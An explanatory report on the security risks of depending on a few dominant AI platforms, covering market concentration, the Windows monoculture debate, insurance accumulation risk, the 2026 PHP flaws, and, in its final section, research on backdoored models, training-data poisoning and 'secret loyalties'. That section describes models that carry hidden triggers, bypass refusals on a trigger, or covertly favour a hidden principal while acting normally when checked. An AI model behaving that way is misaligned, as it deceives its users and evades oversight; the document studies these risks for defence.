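# Security risks of relying on one dominant AI platform, and the designs that limit them

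## What a dominant AI platform is and who can misuse it

An AI platform is a model, a service or a layer of software on which many other organisations build or run their own systems. The company that runs it, called the operator, controls its keys, updates and logs. When a large part of a market depends on one platform, its users face concentration risk, which means that a single flaw, break-in or decision by the operator can affect them all at once.

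A hospital that uses an AI documentation assistant depends on several such platforms. The assistant listens while a doctor talks with a patient, and a draft note appears in the patient's record shortly afterwards. The hospital has a contract only with the company that sold it the assistant, but the words of the consultation may pass through software and machines from half a dozen companies before the note appears.

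### The layers behind one assistant

The application is the part the doctor sees. It holds the recording, the transcript and any parts of the patient's record that the hospital shares with it, and it writes the note. Its vendor can change how it writes notes at every client hospital with a single update, and can switch the product off.

The application runs on an agent framework, software that lets a language model carry out a task in steps. The assistant might fetch the medication list, compare it with what the doctor said, draft the note and propose a follow-up appointment. The framework assembles the text that goes to the model and often holds the passwords for the hospital's other systems, so whoever controls its code can read that text and take actions, such as filing an order nobody asked for. Many frameworks run on the vendor's own machines, where their makers can't see the traffic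 but can still change the software through updates. The framework is a dependency, software that another program needs and usually installs automatically, and a bad release can arrive, or a vital one disappear, without anyone at the hospital having chosen it.

Some vendors send their requests to a model gateway, a service that offers many companies' models through one address and one bill. A gateway can normally read every request and answer. It can also send a request to a different model from the one the vendor picked, alter the text on the way, or refuse the request. A vendor that adopts a gateway to avoid depending on one model company now depends on the gateway.

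The model service runs the model and ordinarily needs each request in readable form. Its operator can install a new version of the model, edit the standing instructions that precede each request, filter the answers or close the vendor's account. The hospital would have trouble noticing the subtler changes, because a language model's output varies anyway and a note that omits an allergy looks like an ordinary mistake.

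A vendor can avoid this service by running an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone may download and use on their own machines. The vendor then relies on a model repository, the website that distributes the files. The repository never receives patient data. It could deliver an altered file or take a file down, but copies already downloaded would keep working.

All of this runs on rented computers. A cloud provider's customers, called tenants, share machines, and the provider's software keeps them apart. Whoever controls that software can ordinarily read a tenant's memory and storage, alter its programs and stop them, unless the tenant pays for hardware that encrypts memory against the provider. The lowest layer is the AI chips, which do the arithmetic. The chip maker usually has no live connection to any of these systems, but a flaw in a chip's design or built-in software would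 be present in every data centre that uses the chip. The maker also decides who gets the next generation of chips.

The blast radius of a failure or compromise is the set of systems and data it can reach. It tends to be larger when the problem starts lower in the technology stack. A mistake by the application vendor affects that vendor's hospitals, while a failure at a large cloud provider can take down the vendor, the gateway and the model service together, along with thousands of businesses outside medicine.

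### How concentrated the layers are

No single statistic covers all these layers, and the available ones measure different things. For chatbots, *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026), compiled by the marketing firm Momentic, gives estimates of web visits from the traffic analyst Similarweb. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports an estimate that also includes mobile app sessions.

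Spending figures for model services come from *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures (2026). The report draws on a September 2026 survey of nearly 400 decision-makers at US companies. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, which ranks first in its figures. The spending shares appear in a Chinese news report by 岳 (2026), *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*, and Rojas (2026) covers coding assistants in *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year*. Marshall (2026) describes a small survey on agent frameworks in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*. *Cloud Market Share Q3* by Haranas (2026) gives cloud estimates from Synergy Research Group, a market analyst.

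One way to compare such different numbers is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which economists calculate by squaring each company's share and adding up the squares. It equals the probability that two units picked at random, such as two visits or two dollars of spending, went to the same company, where a failure would affect both.

| Layer | What the figure counts | Largest shares | Chance that two random picks share a supplier |
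|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots, web only | Visits to seven chatbots, October 2026 (Momentic) | ChatGPT 56.6%, Gemini 24.7%, Claude 11.7% | 0.40 |
| Chatbots, web and apps | Sessions on six chatbots, September 2026 (EconoTimes) | ChatGPT over 81%, every rival under 10% | at least 0.66 |
| Model services | Business spending on models that customers' software calls directly, 2026 (岳) | Anthropic 55%, OpenAI 31%, Google 9% | 0.41 |
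| Coding assistants | Business spending, 2026 (Rojas) | Two companies 70% together, the leader over half | at least 0.29 |
| Agent frameworks | Main platform at 162 companies, August 2026 (Marshall) | OpenAI 33%, Google 24%, Anthropic 11% | at least 0.18 |
| Cloud | Business spending on infrastructure of all kinds, third quarter of 2026 (Haranas) | Amazon 26%, Microsoft 19%, Google 16% | 0.14 |

The two chatbot rows describe nearly the same market one month apart, but one gives ChatGPT a little over half of it and the other gives it four fifths. Most of the gap probably comes from the apps. By a third measure, the clicks that chatbots send to other websites, ChatGPT had 77 percent in April 2026 according to Statcounter's *ChatGPT falls to all-time low* (2026), while Momentic put it at 55 percent of visits that month. Momentic leaves out Meta's assistant, which has no separate website, and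 the big Chinese-language chatbots such as Doubao; adding them would lower every share. ChatGPT's share of web visits fell from about 76 percent in June 2025 to 53 percent in May 2026, according to Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026), and has recovered only slightly since.

Spending on models, by contrast, has become more concentrated. 岳 reports Menlo's estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together took 69 percent of what businesses spent on deploying AI in 2026, up from 50 percent a year earlier. But spending is a poor measure of how widely models are used, because prices differ so much. Open-weight models handled 19 percent of US companies' tokens, the word fragments that models process and suppliers charge for, but earned only 4 percent of the spending. Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot, takes 61 percent of open-weight spending. The best measure for security would be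 the number of important systems that would fail or misbehave if a given supplier did, but none of these surveys measures that.

For gateways, a figure is available for traffic volume but not for market share. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that the company handled 250 trillion tokens in the last full week of November 2026, up from 5.4 trillion in a week at the start of December 2025. Software agents, rather than people typing, sent 79 percent of November's tokens.

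Market share in AI chips and model repositories is hard to express as a single percentage. Nvidia is the leading seller of AI chips, but sales counts can miss the chips that Google and Amazon design and run models on themselves. Hugging Face is the best-known repository for open-weight models, but its download counts include repeated downloads by automated systems and exclude copies that users share elsewhere.

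No company leads at every layer. Anthropic takes more than half of model-service spending, but it is the main agent platform at only one in nine surveyed companies and has 2 percent of the cloud market. OpenAI leads in chatbots and agent frameworks but has about 1 percent of the cloud market. Amazon leads the cloud market and is not among the leaders in any other row of the table. Google comes closest to having a presence at every layer, including chips, but leads none of the markets in the table. The term "single dominant platform" therefore fairly describes the chatbot market and is defensible for model services and coding assistants. A single dominant platform in the cloud or agent frameworks is hypothetical, as is one company controlling the whole stack.

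That is less reassuring than it sounds, because the layers depend on one another. Anthropic rents computing power from both Amazon and Google, so a hospital vendor that chooses Anthropic's model over Google's may still have its requests processed in a Google data centre.

European law has two tests for whether a system matters to society as a whole. The Digital Services Act places extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The AI Act relies mainly on the computing effort behind a model, and presumes a systemic risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, object that the second test may overlook smaller systems deeply embedded in critical infrastructure. A modest speech-recognition model used by most hospitals in a country would fall below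 both thresholds, but its failure would still disrupt care across that country.

### Single points of failure

The broadest expert assessment of these dependencies is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis that more than 100 experts helped to produce. A small number of models, mostly from the United States and China, underpin applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields, with billions of users between them. A fault in one of these models can spread to every application that depends on it, and so to several sectors at once. The report adds that developers and regulators struggle to see all the uses of one model, which makes thorough testing before release very hard, and that repairs after release disrupt the users who rely on it.

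Bengio and colleagues describe a mechanism here but do not estimate how often it operates or how much damage it might cause. The first edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), gave the subject its own section and noted that little research existed on predicting or mitigating single points of failure. The second edition has a narrower scope and covers the subject in a few paragraphs on institutional problems.

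An AI failure can affect many organisations at once because they all use the same model, or because they use different models whose developers relied on similar data or designs. Hacker and colleagues treat these as separate levels of systemic risk, and Bengio and colleagues also warn that models from separate developers may share vulnerabilities. Engineers call it common-cause failure when several systems fail together because they share a component or a weakness. A monoculture is a population of systems so alike that one flaw affects most of them. The term comes from farming, and a 2003 report on Microsoft's dominance made it familiar in computer security. A market with five suppliers can still be a monoculture, which is one reason to read the table above with care.

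The hospital cannot discover much of this by itself. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), which deals with British financial firms, argues that a sector building on the same few outside models acquires a dependency that no member can see or remove on its own. Hospitals are in the same situation. A hospital can ask its vendor which model the assistant uses, but it has no ready way to learn that the regional laboratory, the ambulance dispatcher and its own backup supplier use that model too.

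### Four sources of harm

Suppose the assistant begins to leave drug allergies out of its notes. The hospital would see the same omissions whether the cause was an accident, an outside intruder, an insider at one of the suppliers, or the operator itself.

If the cause was an accident, the model company may have released a version that writes shorter summaries, after tests that happened to include no allergy lists. The hospital had trusted the operator to be competent enough to catch such errors before they reached customers. Operator and hospital still want the same thing, and a quick warning and a return to the old version would largely fix the problem. Accidents are probably the most common of the four.

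An intruder could produce the same notes by stealing an engineer's password and editing the model's standing instructions. This breaks the assumption that the operator can keep strangers out. The hospital's own firewalls and passwords would not stop the change, because it arrives through a supplier that its systems are set up to trust. The operator would want to fix the problem but may not discover it for months.

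An employee with legitimate access could make the same edit out of a grudge, for money or for a foreign government. The login would look normal, and the employee may be able to remove traces of the edit from the logs. Insiders can act against the supplier's intentions and break its internal rules, but customers tend to think of a supplier as a single actor and trust those rules to bind everyone with access.

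Finally, the operator may have made the change on purpose, perhaps to save money on longer notes. It could also leave the notes unchanged but study the consultations for its own purposes. In either case, the hospital can no longer assume that the operator is acting in good faith. Government compulsion is different, because a company may intend to honor its contract but not be free to do so. In June 2026, for example, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models for more than two weeks. A government order to hand over data could also ban the company from telling the customer. Whether the operator acts freely or under orders, the hospital would struggle to get independent evidence, because the logs it would ask for belong to the company whose conduct is in question.

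A defence against one of these threats may do nothing about another. Encrypting the link between the hospital and the model service stops an eavesdropper on the network, but the operator can still read the data because it holds the key at the far end. A contract with heavy penalties gives the operator a reason to behave but does not deter an intruder. Requiring two employees to approve every change to the standing instructions makes it much harder for a lone insider to tamper with them, but offers no protection when the company's management wants the change made.

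## When one shared platform is riskier than many separate ones

A hospital that ran its own AI system on its own machines would still face accidents, intruders and disloyal employees, and it would have fewer specialists to deal with them. Leaving a shared platform therefore trades one kind of risk for another. Security researchers debated this tradeoff in the early 2000s, when the shared platform was Microsoft Windows, and much of their reasoning applies to AI.

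### The case against Windows

Seven security specialists argued in *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, September 2003) that Microsoft's dominance was itself a danger. They cited estimates that Windows held at least 94 percent of the consumer market.

They distinguished two ways of surviving failures, redundancy and diversity. Redundancy means keeping spares. A hospital with two servers can keep working when a disk fails, because the other server's disk is unlikely to fail in the same hour. But if an attacker has found a flaw in the software, every spare running that software has it too. Surviving that attack requires diversity, by which they meant systems different enough that no single attack works on all of them.

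They most feared a cascade, in which each compromised machine attacks others. The Nimda and Slammer worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next, had recently spread this way. Neither had to adapt to its next target, because nearly every target had the same weaknesses. Nimda could exploit any of five weaknesses. A hosted AI service can fail its customers without a cascade, because they all send their requests to the same place. The point about spares still holds, since a second account with the same provider is useful if the first is locked, but not if the model itself has a flaw.

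The other half of their argument is about lock-in, the obstacles that keep users from leaving a product. Microsoft had tied its applications to Windows through complicated, undocumented interfaces that could change at any time, so competitors could not easily build replacements. Users also had years of documents in Microsoft's formats, and colleagues who kept sending them more. Lock-in makes a monoculture last because customers who dislike a product's security can't easily switch. Geer and colleagues expected that even security features would make lock-in worse. They imagined a "trusted" mail program that would connect only to a "trusted" mail server from the same company, justified as a way to keep out viruses.

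They also did not expect patches to solve the problem. Microsoft was releasing one about every six days in 2003. Many home users lacked the skill to keep up, and operators of critical systems hesitated to install patches because a faulty one could stop something vital. The Slammer worm exploited a flaw that had been patched six months earlier.

Their main remedy was a rule that no operating system could run on more than half of the computers in a critical industry or in government. They also wanted Microsoft to publish its interfaces so others could build compatible products. They thought splitting the company would only produce two monopolies.

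This argument rests on principle and analogy, with little measurement. The paper's estimate that Windows had 15 to 35 times as many flaws as its competitors came from a rule of thumb that complexity grows with the square of the amount of code, not from a count of flaws. The trade group that published the paper had campaigned against Microsoft for years, although it said the authors had reached their conclusions independently.

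### The replies

Michael Gartenberg of the market research firm Jupiter Research replied that any popular system attracts attackers, so replacing Windows would only move the problem (Olavsrud, 2003, *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing*). He cited the regular trouble Macintosh users had with viruses in the early 1990s, when Apple's market share was in double digits. He also noted that 16 of the 29 advisories issued the year before by CERT, a US centre for computer-security warnings, involved Linux or other open-source software. Running several operating systems would expose a business to the flaws and support costs of each, so Gartenberg thought it would do better to install patches promptly.

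For a single business, Gartenberg has a point, because an intruder needs only one way in. If a firm runs three independent systems, each with a 1 percent yearly chance of compromise, it has almost a 3 percent chance of a breach somewhere that year and a one in a million chance that all three fall. Gartenberg was counting breaches, while Geer worried about every system failing together. Their disagreement was not about Windows as such, since Geer told Olavsrud's publication that a Linux monoculture would be just as bad.

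In *Monoculture* (2003), a printed exchange with Geer, Dave Aucsmith of Microsoft replied that organisations standardise to save on purchasing, operation and maintenance, and that a company with custom software would have to rebuild it for each system. He observed that an airline does not buy many types of aircraft to reduce the chance that one design defect grounds its whole fleet. The analogy only partly supports him, because different airlines choose different manufacturers. When regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, airlines with Airbus fleets kept flying. If every hospital in a region uses the same AI model, a defect that takes the model out of service affects them all.

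*Security Experts Debate Danger of Computing Monoculture* (Fisher, 2004) records the objections that Scott Charney, Microsoft's chief security strategist, raised in a 2004 debate with Geer. Charney opposed "forced diversity" because he wanted the market to choose products. He also said that Slammer infected a tiny fraction of 1 percent of the machines on the internet and still slowed the network measurably. If so few machines can do that, he argued, the world would need millions of operating systems, not just two. This is a good argument against expecting too much from a second supplier, but the slowdown came through the network, which all the machines also shared.

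Geer himself makes the best case for uniformity. In *The Evolution of Security* (2007), he concedes that when all computers are alike, an organisation can manage them with industrial-scale automation, perhaps well enough to protect every one. When they are all different, no single attack can take them all, but managing them becomes hard. He looks for a mixture. As evidence that some diversity is worth the extra difficulty, he cites simulations at George Mason University in which the risk of general collapse jumped once about 40 percent of computers were alike. If that is right, the 50 percent limit from 2003 was too loose.

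Geer's other evidence is about honeybees. A queen mates with about a dozen males, although the flight could kill her and doom the hive. In an experiment, colonies with many fathers caught infections as often as colonies with one, but more of their workers survived. Geer admits that applying this to computers is speculative, but it illustrates how diversity can limit the damage from attacks without making them rarer.

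Uniformity also brings economies of scale. Watching a system around the clock takes several people whether it serves one customer or a thousand, and a platform operator can spread that cost across its customers, while a small clinic has to bear it alone. The same goes for audits and for specialists in rare kinds of attack. There is little evidence on how much this improves safety, and size doesn't guarantee it. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insurance for AI agents, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) write that the major cloud companies have a proven record of little downtime and good resilience to shocks, but that model providers do not have one yet. A platform with a thousand customers is also a more valuable target than any one of them, so it probably faces more capable attackers.

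### A thousand firms

To estimate how much safer the platform has to be, suppose first that 1,000 firms each run a separate system with an independent 1 percent chance of compromise per year. On average, 10 firms are compromised each year (1,000 × 0.01), and in more than 99 years out of 100 the number is between 3 and 19.

If all 1,000 firms instead share one platform that also has a 1 percent chance of compromise each year, and a compromise reaches every firm, the expected number of victims per year is again 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. But there are no victims in 99 years out of 100, and 1,000 in the remaining year.

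If harm is proportional to the number of victims, one shared platform and many separate ones are equally bad on average, and the shared platform is the better choice once its risk drops below 1 percent. An operator with a competent security team could plausibly keep the risk that low.

Suppose instead that harm grows with the square of the number of victims, so that 10 victims cause 100 units of harm and 1,000 victims cause a million. For the separate systems, the average of the square equals the variance plus the square of the mean:

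1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99 + 10² = 9.9 + 100 = 109.9

For a shared platform whose yearly risk of compromise is *q*, the average is *q* × 1,000,000. At a risk of 1 percent, the average is 10,000, which is 91 times the average for the separate systems. The two averages are equal when *q* = 109.9 / 1,000,000, or about 0.011 percent, which is equivalent to one compromise in roughly 9,100 years.

The same method works for the other arrangements in the table. Each has a 1 percent yearly risk per system or platform unless another figure is listed.

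| Arrangement | Expected victims per year | Average of victims squared |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 separate systems | 10 | 110 |
| Ten platforms with 100 firms each | 10 | 1,090 |
| Two platforms with 500 firms each | 10 | 5,050 |
| One platform | 10 | 10,000 |
| One platform with a risk of 0.011% | 0.11 | 110 |
| One platform where a compromise reaches only 105 firms | 1.05 | 110 |

The row with two platforms represents the 50 percent limit proposed in 2003. Geer and colleagues wrote that this limit would make monoculture risk moot, but here it only halves the squared harm, so Charney was right that two platforms are not many.

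The result depends heavily on the assumptions, and nobody has shown that harm follows a square law in general. If harm grows with the power of 1.5, the platform's risk has to fall to about 0.10 percent, which makes it ten times as safe as its average customer instead of 91 times. Truly separate systems are also rare, and models from different developers tend to share some weaknesses. If a tenth of each firm's risk came from a flaw common to all 1,000, giving them a 0.1 percent chance of failing together each year, the squared harm of the separate systems would rise to about 1,090. A shared platform could then match them with a risk of 0.11 percent.

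The last row of the table drops the assumption that a compromise reaches every customer. A platform with an ordinary 1 percent risk does as well as 1,000 separate systems if an intruder can reach no more than about 105 of its customers. Limiting an intruder to a tenth of the customers is probably easier than cutting the chance of a break-in by a factor of 90.

### Harms that grow faster than the number of victims

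Many costs of a security failure are roughly proportional to the number of victims. A clinic that loses patient records has to notify its patients and replace its passwords, which costs about the same whether or not other clinics are doing it too. Some costs, such as investigation, grow more slowly because investigators need to find a flaw in a shared platform only once.

The working time lost while firms wait for repairs can grow exactly with the square of the number of victims. Suppose the available specialists can restore ten firms a day. After an attack with 10 victims, the average firm waits half a day, and together they lose 5 working days. After an attack with 1,000 victims, a hundred times as many, the average wait is 50 days and the total loss is 50,000 working days, ten thousand times as much.

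Substitutes also run out. Ambulances can go to another hospital when one loses its systems, but not when every hospital in the region loses them on the same night. Some patients will then die who would have lived if the same failures had been spread over a year.

Stolen data can also be worth more in combination. An intruder with records from 10 firms can compare 45 pairs of databases, and one with records from 1,000 firms can compare 499,500. Most pairs would reveal little, but a bank's records joined to a clinic's could be enough for blackmail. Geer and colleagues made a similar argument from Metcalfe's law, which holds that the value of a communications network grows with the square of its number of users, though they admitted such laws are probably imprecise.

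A large enough failure can also damage the wider economy. Trout and colleagues warn that, in the worst case, an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage could erase several trillion dollars of economic output if it set off a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew their cover. They point to the aftermath of the September 11 attacks, when the collapse of terrorism insurance froze construction and grounded aircraft.

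The case against a shared platform is strongest when the risk is loss of service in fields such as hospital care, where failures use up the same substitutes and repair crews. For ordinary theft of records, a well-secured shared platform is probably safer than a thousand small systems with mediocre security.

### How insurers treat the problem

Insurers call this accumulation risk, the danger that many policies will produce claims at the same time. Suppose an insurer covers each of the 1,000 firms for $10 million. Expected claims are $100 million a year whether or not the firms share a platform. But insurers also need enough capital for bad years, and one common measure is the loss they should expect to exceed only once in 250 years. That loss is $190 million, or 19 claims, if the firms use separate systems, and $10 billion if they share a platform with a 1 percent risk.

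The 1-in-250-year loss leaves out rarer disasters. If the platform's risk were 0.3 percent, it would fail less than once in 250 years, so the calculated loss would be zero even though the squared harm would still be 27 times that of the separate systems. Insurers therefore also model particular disasters and estimate the largest loss each could plausibly cause. Trout and colleagues want modelling firms and public authorities to build such scenarios for AI, as they already have for failures of large cloud providers.

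The need is considerable because three model providers reportedly support over 80 percent of deployments. Many developers keep a backup with another provider, and each provider offers several families of models that fail in different ways, which should limit the damage from a failure. Neither would help much against a weakness common to all language models, or a court ruling that suddenly increased the liability of everyone who uses them.

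For now, insurers mostly avoid the risk by excluding large-scale failures of model providers from their policies and limiting payouts to tens of millions of dollars. A hospital's insurance may therefore cover its own mistakes with an AI assistant but not a failure of the underlying model. Other insurers carry the risk without having priced it, because their older policies for cyber incidents or professional liability don't mention AI. Trout works for a company in the AI insurance business and so has an interest in the market's growth, but the exclusions still show that insurers are willing to cover scattered failures but not one that affects everyone at once.

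### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The web has its own monoculture in PHP, a free programming language that runs some 70 percent of websites (Whittaker, 2026, *PHP had a rough week for security*). Two recently disclosed flaws in PHP allowed someone without a login to run code on a server under certain conditions. The flaws were in the parts that manage memory and handle errors, which almost every request to a PHP website uses. This central position made them serious and hard to repair without breaking other software (PHP Foundation, 2026, *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security*).

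A developer found the first signs of the memory flaw in 2024, but the public patch did not come out until October 2026. The security team worked out several repairs, but each had drawbacks, nobody had shown a working attack, and the team, which decided by consensus, could not choose. The Foundation calls the delay a structural failure. On 11 August 2026, the security firm Calif reported a working attack, developed with some help from AI, and OpenAI independently reported the same root cause. The public patch took ten more weeks, and the biggest web hosts received fixes ahead of it. On 20 October, the flaws' identifiers leaked online. EconoTimes' *PHP’s Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026) reports that the maintainers released the patch less than 23 hours after the leak.

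Website operators still had to install the fixed version of PHP. According to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026), they spent the day working out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the new version and how to tell that it had arrived. A volunteer prepared installable packages. *Fixes issued for critical PHP vulnerabilities* (Kelly, 2026) reported that security agencies were telling operators to patch immediately or take their systems offline.

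Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that attackers first tried to exploit PHP2Shell on 17 October, four days before the patch, and that mass activity began soon after the patch. The attempts reached the millions by 22 October, according to Riley (2026) in *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says*.

The known damage was much smaller. Fadilpašić (2026), in *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix*, reported "limited success" among the attackers, and SC Media UK's headline, *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, sums up the position in late October. In the worst case so far, hackers with links to China hit targets in four countries, compromised 24 firewalls and got into a network connected to the US government (Corvin, 2026, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked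 network*). Such intruders try to stay hidden, so the true number of victims may be higher.

This case supports both sides of the old debate. Most of the web had the same flaws at the same time, as Geer and colleagues had feared. But because so many sites ran the same program, a few researchers could find the flaws for all of them, and early fixes to a few large hosts protected many sites before attackers knew where to look. Whittaker gives much of the credit to this coordination and some to luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit.

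PHP was also less uniform than one might infer from the 70 percent figure. In one common setup, an attack on the memory flaw could work before any of the website's own code ran. In another, the attack had to go through each site's own application, so an attack that worked on one site might not work on the next. In the terms of the thousand-firm comparison, the yearly chance of a dangerous shared flaw was far above 0.011 percent, but attackers reached only a small fraction of the sites.

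The economies of scale largely failed to appear, because PHP is free and most who depend on it pay nothing towards its security. Whittaker notes that bug reports are increasing while the number of contributors stays about the same. Between July and mid-October the security team published 15 vulnerabilities and also had to check over 100 other reports that proved mistaken, duplicate or impossible to reproduce. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the team patched seven more critical flaws in November, one of them caused by an incomplete fix in October. In December Irei (2026) was still asking, in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, whether the industry had faced an emergency or overreacted.

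Unlike PHP's maintainers, a company that hosts an AI model has paying customers and can install a fix for all of them at once, without waiting for thousands of administrators to find out what software they run. But a faulty or malicious change would reach those customers just as fast.

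## Hidden access through the model and through the operator's keys

Some malicious changes to a shared platform are very hard for its customers to notice. A tampered model can behave normally until someone gives it a secret signal. Anyone who holds the operator's keys to the service around the model can enter a customer's account and look like an ordinary user.

The evidence for these dangers is uneven. Researchers have planted secret signals in experimental models and proved that some kinds of these signals would be practically impossible to find. In 2023, spies used an operator's stolen key to read the email of senior US officials. But there is no publicly confirmed case of a widely used model deliberately built to serve someone in secret, or of an AI chip with a remote off switch.

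### What a backdoor is

A backdoor is hidden behaviour or access that only someone who knows a secret trigger or key can use. In ordinary software it might be an undocumented password, which a patient programmer could find by reading the code. A model's behaviour comes instead from billions of numbers called weights, and nobody can tell from them what the model will do in every situation.

Ordinary testing doesn't help much either. Suppose the hospital's assistant leaves out drug allergies only when a consultation contains a phrase that turns up by chance once in a million consultations. If the hospital checks 10,000 notes, it has about a 1 percent chance of seeing the fault, and an attacker could choose a much rarer phrase.

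*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) examines whether better tests could solve the problem. In its example, a bank hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can turn any rejection into an approval by making a tiny change to the application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested. The company could then sell these changes to applicants, and the bank's accuracy checks would not reveal the backdoor.

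The backdoor is undetectable if no practical test can tell the dishonest model from one that the company trained honestly. Let *D* be any test that runs in a reasonable time and outputs 1 when it suspects a backdoor. The definition requires the difference

|Pr[*D*(dishonest model) = 1] − Pr[*D*(honest model) = 1]|

to be negligible, which means that it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial as the key gets longer. A test that meets this condition does no better than guessing.

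### What the theorem covers

Whether the bank can detect a backdoor depends on how much of the model it can see. If it can only submit applications and read the decisions, the company can put an undetectable backdoor into any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nearly all of modern cryptography depends on them.

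The backdoor responds only to inputs that contain a valid digital signature, a number that anyone can check but only the holder of a private key can produce. Finding an application for which the models with and without the backdoor give different results would therefore require forging a signature. Seeing other people's doctored applications does not help anyone make a new one.

A bank that also has the weights might notice the part of the model that checks signatures, because this design does not hide it. The bank still could not find an input that triggers the backdoor.

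Goldwasser and colleagues proved a stronger result for a much narrower class of models. Even with the complete model and all the training data, the bank cannot tell whether there is a backdoor. The company runs the training procedure the bank asked for, on the bank's own data, and tampers only with the procedure's random numbers. Telling these numbers from truly random ones would require solving certain problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, that cryptographers believe are too hard to solve in practice. A similar construction for another type of network relies on a different hard problem. In both constructions, unlike in the signature design, anyone who compares one doctored application with the original can doctor others in the same way.

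This stronger result does not cover today's language models. It applies to networks with a single hidden layer of random weights that training leaves unchanged, while language models have many layers and training adjusts all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether the backdoor in this result could survive further training. Their signature design can, because they showed how to rebuild any network so that the standard training method no longer changes it.

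The theorem is also about detection, and a customer may be able to disable a backdoor without finding it. The bank could add a little random noise to every application to blur small alterations, but a company that knew how much noise to expect could design the backdoor to use larger ones. The bank could instead supply the random numbers itself and demand a mathematical proof that the company followed the agreed procedure. This is expensive and doesn't suit a customer who is paying for the company's expertise as well as its computers.

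Nothing here shows that any company has done this. But when a customer does not trust whoever trained the model, an inspection that finds nothing wrong is weaker evidence than it seems.

### Poisoned training data

An outsider has fewer options than the company that trains a model, but can try to poison the training data, much of which comes from public web pages. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text.

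Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights). In the main comparison, the researchers trained each model on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest received more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text and trained three copies of each version.

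The researchers chose a harmless behaviour, in which the model produces gibberish after a trigger phrase and otherwise writes normally. They measured the effect by perplexity, roughly how unpredictable a text is, where a rise of 50 meant visibly worse writing. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by over 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough at any size. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training text and 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's.

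The pattern also held in fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a finished model to a task. In one experiment, the trigger made the open-weight model Llama 3.1 8B answer harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. The number of poisoned examples needed changed little when the number of clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

This result does not show that 250 web pages could corrupt a leading commercial model. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors from early training survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German slowly weakened as the model trained on clean text. Anthropic, which took part in the study, says it is unclear whether the result holds for larger models or more complex behaviour. It also argues that attackers' main difficulty is getting any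 particular document into a company's training data, rather than writing enough documents, and that defenders can inspect the data afterwards.

Still, if the number of poisoned documents an attack needs is constant, adding more clean data is a poor defence. Competing companies also collect much of the same public text, so one set of poisoned pages could affect several models that look independent.

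Poisoning has a limit that does not apply to the dishonest loan company. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who works only through the labels of poisoned examples cannot install a trigger rule that is impossible for others to learn. If the model learned the rule from a certain number of examples, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can repeat the training and learn it too.

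In Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attacker and the defender both succeeded when the secret rule was easy to learn, and both did no better than chance when it was cryptographically hard.

The defender needs the model's weights and a good supply of inputs that trigger the backdoor, perhaps from the investigation of an earlier attack. An operator might have both, but a hospital that rents access to a model normally has neither. The proof also doesn't apply to someone who can edit the weights directly. Kaneko cites 2024 work in which Draguns and colleagues planted a cryptographic backdoor this way. An operator is therefore better able to uncover an outsider's poisoning than its customers are to uncover a backdoor planted by the operator.

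### Secret loyalties

A secret loyalty is a model's hidden disposition to advance the interests of a particular person or group, whom researchers call the principal. The attacker supplies the goal and the model selects actions that serve it, whereas a backdoor with a fixed trigger produces behavior its maker chose in advance.

A fixed trigger might make the hospital's assistant omit allergies whenever a certain phrase appears. An assistant secretly loyal to a drug company could be much subtler, describing the company's products a little more warmly when the evidence is balanced and behaving normally when someone seems to be checking. If the hospital later asked it to draft a purchasing policy, it might favor the company in that too, although nobody had trained it to do so.

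A research agenda published in 2026 sorts secret loyalties by when they are active and by how much freedom the model has. A model with a narrow loyalty might wait for a password and then perform one set action, which is nearly the same as an ordinary backdoor. A model with a broad loyalty would look for opportunities in every conversation and choose its own methods. The definition covers only loyalties that someone installs on purpose, not unwanted aims that a model develops by accident.

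The agenda gives two reasons for concern: armed forces and national laboratories already use leading models, and AI increasingly helps to build its own successors. A loyal model could try to pass its loyalty on to the next one. On a dominant platform, copies of the same model could also favour the same principal in thousands of organisations without communicating with each other.

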